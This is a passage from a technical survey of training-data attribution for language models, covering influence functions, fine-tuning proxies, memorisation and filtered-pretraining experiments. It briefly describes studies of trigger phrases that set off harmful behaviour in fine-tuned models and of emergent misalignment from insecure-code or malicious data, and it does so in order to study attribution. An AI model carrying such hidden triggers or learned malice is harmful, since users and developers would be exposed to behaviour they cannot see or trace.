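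However, variation between checkpoints is a proxy for variation between runs, and a stable score may be consistently wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between gradients varied much less across seeds than the true effects did, which they took as a sign of overconfidence.

Fine-tuning runs are short enough to repeat. The noise ratios in the table are much lower for the two fine-tuned language models than for the image classifier trained from scratch, but all the runs for each language model started from the same pre-trained parameters, so the ratios include no variation from pre-training. When a developer can afford to pre-train a model only once, nobody can measure that variation directly.

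## Fine-tuning as a stand-in for pre-training

Researchers who cannot repeat a pre-training run often fine-tune the finished model instead, either on the data they want to study or on everything except that data. This proxy differs from the real treatment in when and how many times the model trains on the text, and in how much other training follows. The two are easy to confuse because the text, the model and the loss function can all be the same.

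### What a model retains of a private text

König and colleagues use privacy to illustrate the problem. Suppose a company wants to know whether a language model could reveal private letters in its pre-training data. The model would normally have processed each letter once, among billions of other passages. But studies of privacy and of unlearning (making a model forget chosen data) often fine-tune a finished model on the private text for several epochs. König and colleagues argue that this tends to overestimate leakage from pre-training, so a developer who relies on such studies may give up performance for protection the model does not need.

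Repetition and recency both inflate the effect measured by fine-tuning. Suppose each exposure to a text raises the model's log-probability for it by 1, and every 1,000 later steps erase a tenth of the remaining gain. A text seen once, 20,000 steps before the end of pre-training, keeps a gain of 0.12. A text seen at the end of each of five 1,000-step fine-tuning epochs has a final gain of 4.1, 34 times as large. Repetition contributes a factor of about 4 and recency a factor of about 8.

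In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) measured how fast such traces fade, using membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a model was trained on a given example. Halfway through training an image classifier, they inserted a batch that contained each test example ten times. The attack's precision was very high just afterwards, but fell to roughly 65% over the next ten epochs, or about 50,000 steps (random guessing would give 50%). In a speech model, planted phrases that had appeared 20 times became much harder to extract within 10,000 steps of their last use. Random strings planted in a language model with 110 million parameters also faded, whether the batch contained one copy of a string or a hundred. But models trained deterministically did not forget, which suggests that the randomness of training contributes to forgetting.

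*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reports the clearest figures on repetition, from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens with benchmark questions and their answers scattered through the data. Including four copies of each question raised accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. Showing the model a planted string of rare tokens 16 times instead of once doubled the measured privacy risk. A standard membership attack found no signal for ordinary text that appeared only once.

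These results support König and colleagues' argument for a unique text that the model sees early in pre-training. The argument is weaker for a text that has hundreds of copies on the web or that a developer places near the end of the run, because pre-training then also involves repetition or recency. If a hospital plans to fine-tune a model on its patients' records, a fine-tuning experiment is the right one.

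### When further training is the right standard

Some of the evidence for influence functions also uses fine-tuning in place of pre-training. Ruis and colleagues, for instance, checked their scores by removing fine-tuning examples but drew conclusions about pre-training documents. Similarly, some small-network studies used warm starts, rather than retraining from scratch, as the ground truth.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that further training is nevertheless the right standard for some purposes. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has no access to the training algorithm or intermediate checkpoints, and so cannot find out how much an example contributed to the model. They can still ask how sensitive the finished model is to that example. To measure this, Wei and colleagues train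 the model further with and without the example and compare the results:

sensitivity = E[g(θ₋ᵢ) − g(θ_all)]

Here g is the loss on the query, θ₋ᵢ and θ_all are the parameters after further training without example i and with all examples, respectively, and E is an average over random data orders. The subtraction removes the effect of extra training, as in Bae and colleagues' comparison of two continued runs, but the averaging is new.

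Wei and colleagues then derived the existing estimates from this definition. If the extra training is brief, a linear approximation to the training loss gives gradient similarity, and a quadratic approximation gives the damped influence function. The derivation doesn't require a convex loss or a converged model, but if training stopped early, it produces an extra term that the usual formula leaves out. The definition gives the influence function a clear target to approximate, and unlike the PBRF, this target uses the ordinary training loss.

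The estimates did not match that target very well. Wei and colleagues tested them on four tabular data sets, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a BERT model for sentence sentiment. They left out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time and averaged over 100 random orders, which took about 1,000 GPU-hours for BERT alone. Gradient similarity often matched the measured sensitivities well at first, but the match got worse as the extra training continued. Influence functions such as LiSSA were more stable but never matched the sensitivities as well as gradient similarity did at its best. Every method did much worse on the images and sentences than on the tables. Averaging improved the match, mostly within the first 10 or 20 orders.

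On the two tabular regression tasks, Wei and colleagues also retrained from scratch without each example, and the estimates were nearly uncorrelated with the results. Noise between seeds may partly explain the low correlation, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues found it to be large in a similar task. But even a perfect measurement of sensitivity would not account for the warm-start gap. It is also unclear how much further training to do, because too little may have no measurable effect and too much produces a model that no longer resembles the one under study.

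Measured sensitivity can still help find errors. After one epoch of further training, it separated mislabelled from correctly labelled sentences almost perfectly, but it was much less reliable on the tabular data.

### Do influence functions work on large language models?

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that they mostly do not. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b with LoRA and tested whether various scores picked out the training examples the researchers expected to matter. In the first task, the query was a harmful response, and the expected examples were 20 harmful ones mixed with harmless instructions. In the second, the queries came from several classes, such as emotions or types of arithmetic problem, and the expected examples were from the same class as the query. In the third, the query contained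 a trigger phrase that set off harmful behaviour, and the expected examples contained the same phrase.

The table gives the percentage of queries for which Llama2-7b's top-ranked example was of the expected kind. DataInf is a fast approximation to the influence function. Representation similarity compares the model's internal activations for the two texts and ignores gradients.

| Task | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
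|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions, five classes | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammar, ten classes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, ten classes | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| One trigger phrase | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Five trigger phrases | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

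Because 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, choosing at random would succeed 8% of the time. None of the gradient-based scores did better than that, and two did far worse.

Most of these tests measure whether a method finds similar examples, which representation similarity is built to do. Like keyword search, it could find them even if the model had learned nothing from them. The harmful-data task is more informative because Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on harmless data alone. That model gave harmful answers to 0.48% of test prompts, compared with 90.48% for the model trained on the mixture. The harmful examples clearly caused the behaviour as a group, but ranking examples by influence score did not find them. Any one of the 20 may still have had little effect on its own, since the model could learn the same behaviour from the other 19.

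Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method selected. Examples selected by representation similarity gave better results on emotions and grammar, while on arithmetic all the methods did about as well as the full training set. This shows which examples make a good small training set, not what removing them from the full set would do.

They propose three causes for the failures. One is error in approximating the inverse Hessian. They argue that most directions in a LoRA model are flat, so damping makes the inverse close to a constant multiple of the identity matrix, and the estimate reduces to gradient similarity. But the inverse is nearly constant only across the flat directions. With damping of 0.1, it is 10 in a completely flat direction, 9.9 where the curvature is 0.001, and 0.099 where the curvature is 10. An accurate solver would preserve that difference.

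The solvers in these tests apparently did not approximate the inverse Hessian accurately. LiSSA's results are almost identical to those of gradient similarity, and Wei and colleagues found that DataInf's scores are also nearly the same as gradient similarity's. The experiments therefore hardly tested what an accurate inverse Hessian would add.

A second proposed cause is that it's hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of the gradient-based scores fluctuated between checkpoints, while representation similarity stayed accurate throughout.

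Li and colleagues consider the third cause the most fundamental, which is that changes in parameters need not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This is a weak argument against influence functions, because they multiply the parameter shift by the query's gradient and so depend on the shift's direction as well as its length. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, about the distance expected if their shifts were at right angles.

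Later results also suggest that the problem lies more in how influence is calculated than in how it is defined. MAGIC's near-perfect predictions for a LoRA-tuned Gemma-2B show that a derivative with respect to the weights on training examples can predict how a language model's loss will change, though they don't show that MAGIC would find Li and colleagues' harmful examples.

Li and colleagues' experiments used small fine-tuning sets and 7-billion-parameter models, and did not involve pre-training. König and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper among their evidence that the assumptions behind influence functions fail for frontier models. That claim may well be true, but their evidence for it rests partly on using fine-tuning as a stand-in for pre-training, the kind of substitution they warn about in their own framework.

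### Training on the output instead of the data

Another proxy trains the model on the query and measures how the loss on each training example changes, which reverses the usual direction of influence. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (Ko, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposed this to save computation. Computing a gradient for every training example is slow, but this method updates the model once on the query and needs only the loss on each training example before and after that update.

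This might work because the Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the query and the example leaves the influence formula unchanged. The slopes in the two directions are therefore equal, but the actual effects can differ. For the earlier model trained on 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, with 20 as the query, the linear estimate is 40 in both directions. Removing the 30 actually raises the query's loss by 62.5, while adding the query to the training data lowers the loss on the 30 by only 31.9.

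For the reversed effect to stand in for the original, several things must hold:

- Both changes must be small enough for the linear approximation to work.
- The update on the query must account for the curvature of the training loss. A plain gradient step gives gradient similarity instead of influence.
- Continuing from the finished model must give nearly the same result as training from scratch with the query included.

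Ko and colleagues compared the two directions by retraining. For single examples in logistic regression, the Pearson correlations were between 0.97 and 0.998 on three image datasets. For a small convolutional network, the effects of single examples were too noisy to compare, so they compared groups of images instead, each with a different share of wrong labels, from none to all. The correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.98, but this was an easy test, because a group full of wrong labels stands out in either direction.

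Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, apply the idea to sentences generated by a language model. Starting from the finished model, they take ten steps that make the sentence more likely and, separately, ten that make it less likely. They adjust each step with a diagonal approximation to the curvature. A training passage's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two resulting models. Using both directions worked better than using either one alone, perhaps partly because the subtraction cancels the first error term from curvature.

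That cancellation can also hide an effect. In the earlier model with parameters a and b, the trained model fits the second example, b = 2, perfectly. Moving b up or down by the same amount raises that example's loss equally, so the difference is zero, even though a model trained without the example would have had b = 1. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the score does not distinguish passages that made the sentence more likely from those that made it less likely.

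Berdoz and colleagues trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literary texts. Their main test takes one gradient step on the 1 to 20 passages that a method ranks highest, then measures how much the probability of the generated sentence changes. With 20 Wikipedia passages, the probability changed by 77% for their method, 68% for the BM25 keyword search, 10% for TrackStar and 9% for random passages. This test is a brief round of further training, so it checks one proxy with another. It also favours methods that find text resembling the sentence, which explains why keyword search does so well and comes first when the test uses only the top passage.

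They therefore retrained the literary model from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest. Removing the passages their own method ranked highest raised the loss on the generated sentences the most. This is the right treatment, and the result is encouraging, but the experiment covers only four sentences and a corpus of two million tokens, about 100,000 times smaller than the one Bordt and Pawelczyk used.

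### Keeping the treatment inside one run

Some studies avoid the substitution by measuring how training on a text affects the model during a normal pre-training run. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) use difference-in-differences, a method from economics. They record the model's average log-probability for a group of texts just before it trains on them and again at a later checkpoint. From this change they subtract the change for held-out texts over the same period, which measures the model's general improvement.

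If the average for the trained texts rises from −100 to −90 while the average for the held-out texts rises from −101 to −96, the estimated effect is 10 − 5 = 5. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both averages would have risen by the same amount if the model had not trained on the trained texts, and that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints. Memorisation immediately after training on a text was strongest in the earlier part of the run and roughly followed the learning rate. It then faded, and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect on many groups was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and memorisation was strongest for the texts seen last.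 Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the smallest had no lasting memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suggest that developers put texts they don't want a model to memorise early in training.

This is strong evidence for a recency effect in pre-training itself, but only on average. The average effect of a group of texts can be near zero even if the model has completely memorised one text in the group, and that text may be the one that matters for privacy.

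The comparison also assumes that training on one text does not affect the outcome for another, an assumption König and colleagues call no interference. They doubt it, because every update changes parameters that the model uses for all texts. In the example above, suppose that training on the first group also raised the held-out average by 1. Without that spillover, the held-out average would have risen by only 4, so the true effect is 6 instead of 5.

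An influence score estimates interference, because it predicts how training on one document changes the model's response to another text, the query. A design that assumes no interference can measure how well a model has memorized a document, but it cannot identify which documents influenced the model's answer to a new question.

Bordt and Pawelczyk apply the assumption to whole experiments. They included ten in a single training run, among them the benchmark questions and planted strings described above, and altered 1.8% of the training tokens in total. The results are valid only if each experiment's outcome has the same distribution regardless of which others are present. Overall performance hardly changed. The model scored 55.15% on 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without the experiments.

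To look for interference between experiments, they trained an intermediate checkpoint for a few steps with about 1% of the data replaced by material from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the others. They found no significant effects. The test can detect interference, since training on the answers to one science benchmark, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on the related ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. But it is another short round of further training, so it could miss interactions that build up over 100,000 steps.

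The test was also unsuitable for one of the ten experiments, in which interference between texts is hard to avoid. The model completed 74.4% of a set of sequences word for word although none of them had appeared verbatim in its training data, so it must have learned the wording from other texts. The full run reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, which is better evidence that the experiments did not disturb one another. That comparison keeps pre-training as the treatment, but the main findings could agree even if the effects differed moderately in size.

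## Removing grammar and facts from pre-training data: a controlled test in 2026

The simplest way to keep pre-training as the treatment is to pre-train twice, once with the text in question and once without it. In *Under the Influence*, Johannes Sindlinger and colleagues at the IT University of Copenhagen did this with small language models, then checked whether influence scores pointed to the text they had removed.

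They filtered out four grammatical patterns, training a separate model without each one:

- Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself").
- Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" (not "There are all cars").
- Word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" (not "Which ran girls?").
- Negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore" (not "I'm playing anymore").

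They also filtered out facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Their benchmark presents each fact in three phrasings with a list of possible answers, and they counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in all three. They kept only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences of the training text. That left 601 facts for Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 3,221 for Wikipedia. For each of these facts that the full model had learned, they deleted every sentence naming both entities. They also deleted sentences naming only one of them, unless that entity had at least 30,000 mentions.

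The models were GPT-2-style, with 125 or 356 million parameters, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each filtered model started from the same initial parameters as its full counterpart but processed the text in a different order. The table shows results for the largest training sets. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar tests.

| Removed text | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Queries only the full model got right | Queries only the filtered model got right |
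|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 | 103 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 | 1 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 | 1 |
| Question word order | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 | 49 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 of 601 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 of 3,221 | 158 |

Filtering brought three of the grammar scores near or below chance. The score for quantifiers stayed high, perhaps because the filter missed about a fifth of the relevant sentences in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

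The gains in the last column suggest that some of the measured changes may be noise. Removing text can cause some gains. For example, deleting sentences about Warsaw makes it a weaker rival answer, which can let "Prague" win for the Czech Republic. But each row compares a single pair of training runs, and chance alone would produce both gains and losses. If chance explains the 30 facts gained in Common Corpus, it could explain a similar number of the 52 lost, and more than half of the queries for those lost facts would not depend on the removed text.

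### What the scores recovered

Sindlinger and colleagues kept the queries that only the full model got right. For each query, they subtracted a training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct version, which cancels much of what the two versions share. They ranked about five million training sentences by this difference and counted how many of the top ten contained the removed pattern. The table gives the average percentage for three gradient-based methods.

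| Pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Question word order | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

For facts, a hit had to name both entities. TrackStar did best, and the highest rates were 35% in Common Corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. These rates are well above chance, because the deleted sentences for all the facts together made up only about 1% of each corpus.

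BM25 keyword search scored perfectly on reflexives, matched the best gradient-based method on question word order, and did worse on everything else. Its perfect score follows almost directly from the set-up, because the researchers used a list of reflexive words to define the text they removed, and the two versions of each query differ only in such a word. For negative polarity items such as "anymore", the two versions usually differ in the negation, so the search looks for "not" instead of the item itself.

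The influence scores also depended heavily on shared words. Of the reflexive sentences K-FAC retrieved for the largest model, 96% contained the same reflexive as the query. To test whether the scores also reflected learning, the researchers compared queries the model had learned from the removed text with queries it had not. Recovery was higher for the learned queries in nearly every comparison, but only slightly for reflexives and question word order.

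Recovery of reflexives was also higher in models trained on less text. Yet with 68 million training tokens, filtering out reflexives raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%. A method can therefore retrieve the expected text most reliably in a model that did not measurably benefit from it.

### Wrong scores or indirect evidence

For facts in the Wikipedia model, 19% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten named both entities and so had the removed property, while 66% named only one. Either the scores for the sentences without the property were wrong, or the model had learned, for example, that Paris is in France partly from sentences that mention Paris but not France.

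Removing the fact-bearing text lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points in Common Corpus and 3.2 in Wikipedia, which seems to favour indirect learning. Of the 659 Wikipedia facts that the full model had learned, the filtered model still got 398 right. It may have inferred some of these from other text, guessed others because one answer on the list was much more common than the others, and learned the rest from sentences in which the filter did not recognise a name.

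However, the researchers computed recovery only for facts that the filtered model got wrong, which excludes those 398. For the facts they did score, the remaining text was apparently not enough. The overall drop shows that models can often do without direct statements of a fact, but not that the single-entity sentences in the rankings taught the model anything.

The scoring rule also understates the recovery rates for facts. The filter deleted single-entity sentences for all but the most common entities, so some of the 66% were in the text whose removal made the model lose the fact. The researchers still counted them as misses.

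Other misses look like errors. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. A more exact version of K-FAC would probably not have helped much with the grammatical patterns, because adding the eigenvalue correction that turns it into EK-FAC raised average recovery on them only from 55.9% to 56.1%.

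For grammar, most of the misses were at least related to the pattern. A query about "The boy hurt himself", for example, might retrieve a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee". Finding out whether such sentences matter requires removing them too, which Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did for 15 grammatical phenomena in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and ranked every sentence by its EK-FAC influence on each phenomenon. They set aside all sentences that showed the phenomenon directly, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remained, and trained again from the same initial parameters.

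Removing the sentences chosen for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop appeared for all 15 phenomena in all five models and ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for a different phenomenon typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the method had not simply found text that is useful for everything. Removing the 60,000 best keyword matches also lowered accuracy less.

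This is strong evidence that sentences that don't contain a grammatical pattern can help a model learn it, and that influence scores can find those sentences. The result also bears on the dispute over what influence functions estimate. Dai and colleagues accept that their scores approximate the PBRF rather than retraining, but the sentences those scores selected also had an effect when training restarted from scratch.

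Their results do not settle every question about indirect evidence:

- The drops were generally largest for phenomena that the models had barely learned, so some of the removed sentences may have supported fragile habits rather than a grammatical rule.
- The test sentences came from the same templates as the queries.
- The researchers did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed.
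- For five phenomena, removing the top indirect sentences hurt more than removing 60,000 direct ones. But they chose the direct ones at random, so this does not show that indirect evidence matters more.

No one has run the same test on facts by removing the highest-ranked single-entity sentences and retraining. Until someone does, both explanations remain possible for facts, and both are probably partly true.

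Both studies remove whole groups of sentences, while an influence score estimates the effect of a single sentence. In a corpus with thousands of reflexives, even a perfect leave-one-out score might not rank any of them highly, so the scores' failure to recover the removed text is weaker evidence against them than it first appears. Sindlinger and colleagues also used only one random seed, and no model in either study had more than 356 million parameters.

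### Measuring a trait instead of a sentence

Construct validity applies to a study's outcome as well as its treatment. The usual outcome is the loss on a particular piece of text, which may be a poor measure of what researchers want to explain.

The choice between two reasonable measures of a model's preference can change the results. Sindlinger and colleagues judged that a model preferred a sentence if it gave the whole sentence a higher probability. This puts "himself" at a disadvantage, because their tokenizer splits it into two tokens and leaves the other reflexives whole. Adjusting for length left the influence scores unchanged but changed which reflexive queries counted as depending on the removed text. The number of these queries fell from 354 to 222, and K-FAC's recovery rate rose from 30% to 46%.

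The problem is worse for a broad trait such as sycophancy or malice, which a model can express in many ways. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that influence scores based on the loss on one response favour training examples that share its wording or incidental topics. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, the standard method picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

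They measure the trait inside the model instead. A concept vector v is a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait. If a(x) is the activation for a text x, the product v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence puts this quantity in place of the query's loss:

influence on the trait = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

The Hessian and the training example's gradient stay the same, so the calculation takes about as long as before.

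To test Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flaws were bad medical advice, insecure code, mathematical mistakes and malicious opinions. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. They ranked the examples, retrained without those at the top, and had another language model rate how "evil" the answers were. On all four datasets, removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence worked better than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. They also used the rankings to find harmful examples whose effect was hidden in the full dataset. Fine-tuning on all the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while fine-tuning on only the highest-ranked examples gave a score about ten times as high.

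The advantage was smaller on real data. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on a public collection of assistant conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. The best result came from a simpler method, which multiplies each example's activation by the concept vector and ignores gradients. Fine-tuning on the 5% of conversations this method ranked safest gave the same instruction score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. The simpler method was also about 20 times faster, but it sometimes failed completely when the training data did not resemble the trait, as with the mathematical mistakes.

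These experiments support the complaint about outcomes, because changing only the outcome improved the results of actually removing data. But a concept vector is also a proxy, and is only as good as its match with the behaviour. The simple filter's success also shows that harmful examples can sometimes be found without estimating what training on them would do.

### Rankings that depend on the test

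Earlier comparisons disagree about whether keyword search or influence functions do better, and they differ in too many ways to tell why. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, changed one feature of the data at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact.

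With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK recovered less than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the queries reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented functions had distinctive names. The ranking of the methods therefore depends partly on how often the corpus repeats a fact and how unusual the fact's wording is.

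Yu and colleagues trace part of the failure to the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the usual cross-entropy loss is −log p. They replaced it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), when computing gradients. The two gradients are related by

∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) · ∇(negative log-odds)

At p = 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is 1% as long as the other gradient. The better a model has learned a token, the less that token contributes to the cross-entropy gradient, even if it states the fact. This is a milder version of the problem with memorised examples, whose gradients and estimated influence are both zero. Averaging over a long document further reduces the weight of the few informative tokens.

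Using log-odds and keeping only the highest-scoring tokens raised recovery of the right documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On an existing fact-tracing benchmark, the researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained. Switching to log-odds increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

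The modified score is no longer the derivative that the influence formula defines, because the models were still trained with cross-entropy. Yet it predicts the effect of removal better than the unmodified score does, which suggests that, for well-learned facts, the slope at the end of training poorly predicts the effect of deletion.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods with one another, rather than with a correct answer, on seven models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, external text embeddings or shared words. Methods that used different kinds of information showed little agreement on which documents mattered, and the choice of model hardly affected this.

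They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods that used the same kind of information. Even that accuracy may overstate how well the methods agree, because the test fits the direction of the relationship separately for each query. Two methods that rank documents in opposite orders could therefore still predict each other well.

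Implementation can also affect the rankings. When Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients in different ways for the same K-FAC formula, the rank correlation between the resulting scores was sometimes as low as 0.20. The check covered only 16 pairs of queries, but it suggests that knowing which method was used may not be enough to reproduce a ranking.

One response is to judge rankings by their usefulness rather than their correctness. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) propose judging attribution by whether it helps developers choose better pre-training data. Attribution would have to yield a general rule about what makes text useful. On a new corpus, that rule would have to beat selection methods that use less computation, even after counting the computation spent on attribution. They say their position would fail if attribution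 could not do this.

Matlin and colleagues' main example is an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC influence scores to reduce toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The scores were more useful for individual tokens. Penalising about 2% of tokens during pre-training cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters. Matlin and colleagues point out that this result has not met their own standard, because the experiment did not test the rule on a new corpus or compare it with a lightweight toxicity classifier at equal compute.

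A strength of the proposal is that it sets a test that attribution could clearly fail. But Matlin and colleagues also stress that the past contribution of data differs from its future value. Text that taught a model to add may be useless for further training once the model can add. Success at choosing data would therefore not show that a method had correctly identified the source of an existing ability, which many other uses of attribution require.

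### Paying and blaming data owners

One such use is payment, where mistakes are harder to catch than in a search for mislabelled data. If a company divides money among publishers by influence score, an error shifts income from one publisher to another, and neither can easily tell. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of unfair compensation, unwarranted blame and the removal of data wrongly classified as harmful.

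Suppose a company pays $100 for each factual answer and splits it equally among the owners of the ten top-ranked sentences. At the rates for K-FAC on Wikipedia, $19 would go to sentences naming both entities and $66 to sentences naming only one. Whether that is unfair depends on how much the model learned from single-entity sentences, which nobody has tested. Paying for fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." would be harder to defend. An owner who understood the scoring could also earn more by cutting articles into pieces.

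Even with perfect leave-one-out scores, a scheme for paying publishers would need a rule for dividing shared effects, and influence functions do not supply one. If a hundred publishers all state the same fact, a scheme based on those scores might pay none of them, although the model could not have learned the fact without the group.

The same redundancy matters for blame, since a document with a low score may be one of many that taught the same harmful behaviour. Some documents may also score highly only because they share words with the output. Because methods disagree, Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports their claim about influence. Agreeing on the method, the outcome and the unit of text before anyone sees the scores would limit this risk, though it would not make the chosen method accurate.

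An accusation that could harm someone's finances or reputation should rest on retraining without the data in question, repeated with several seeds. This is possible for small models. Dai and colleagues trained 270 of them to check their groups of sentences, which took most of their roughly 5,700 GPU-hours. When a developer can afford to train a model only once, an influence score can justify investigating a source, but not a precise payment or a finding of fault. The score also can't establish whether the developer was entitled to use the text because, as Matlin and colleagues note, evidence that data contributed to a model never amounts to permission to train on it.
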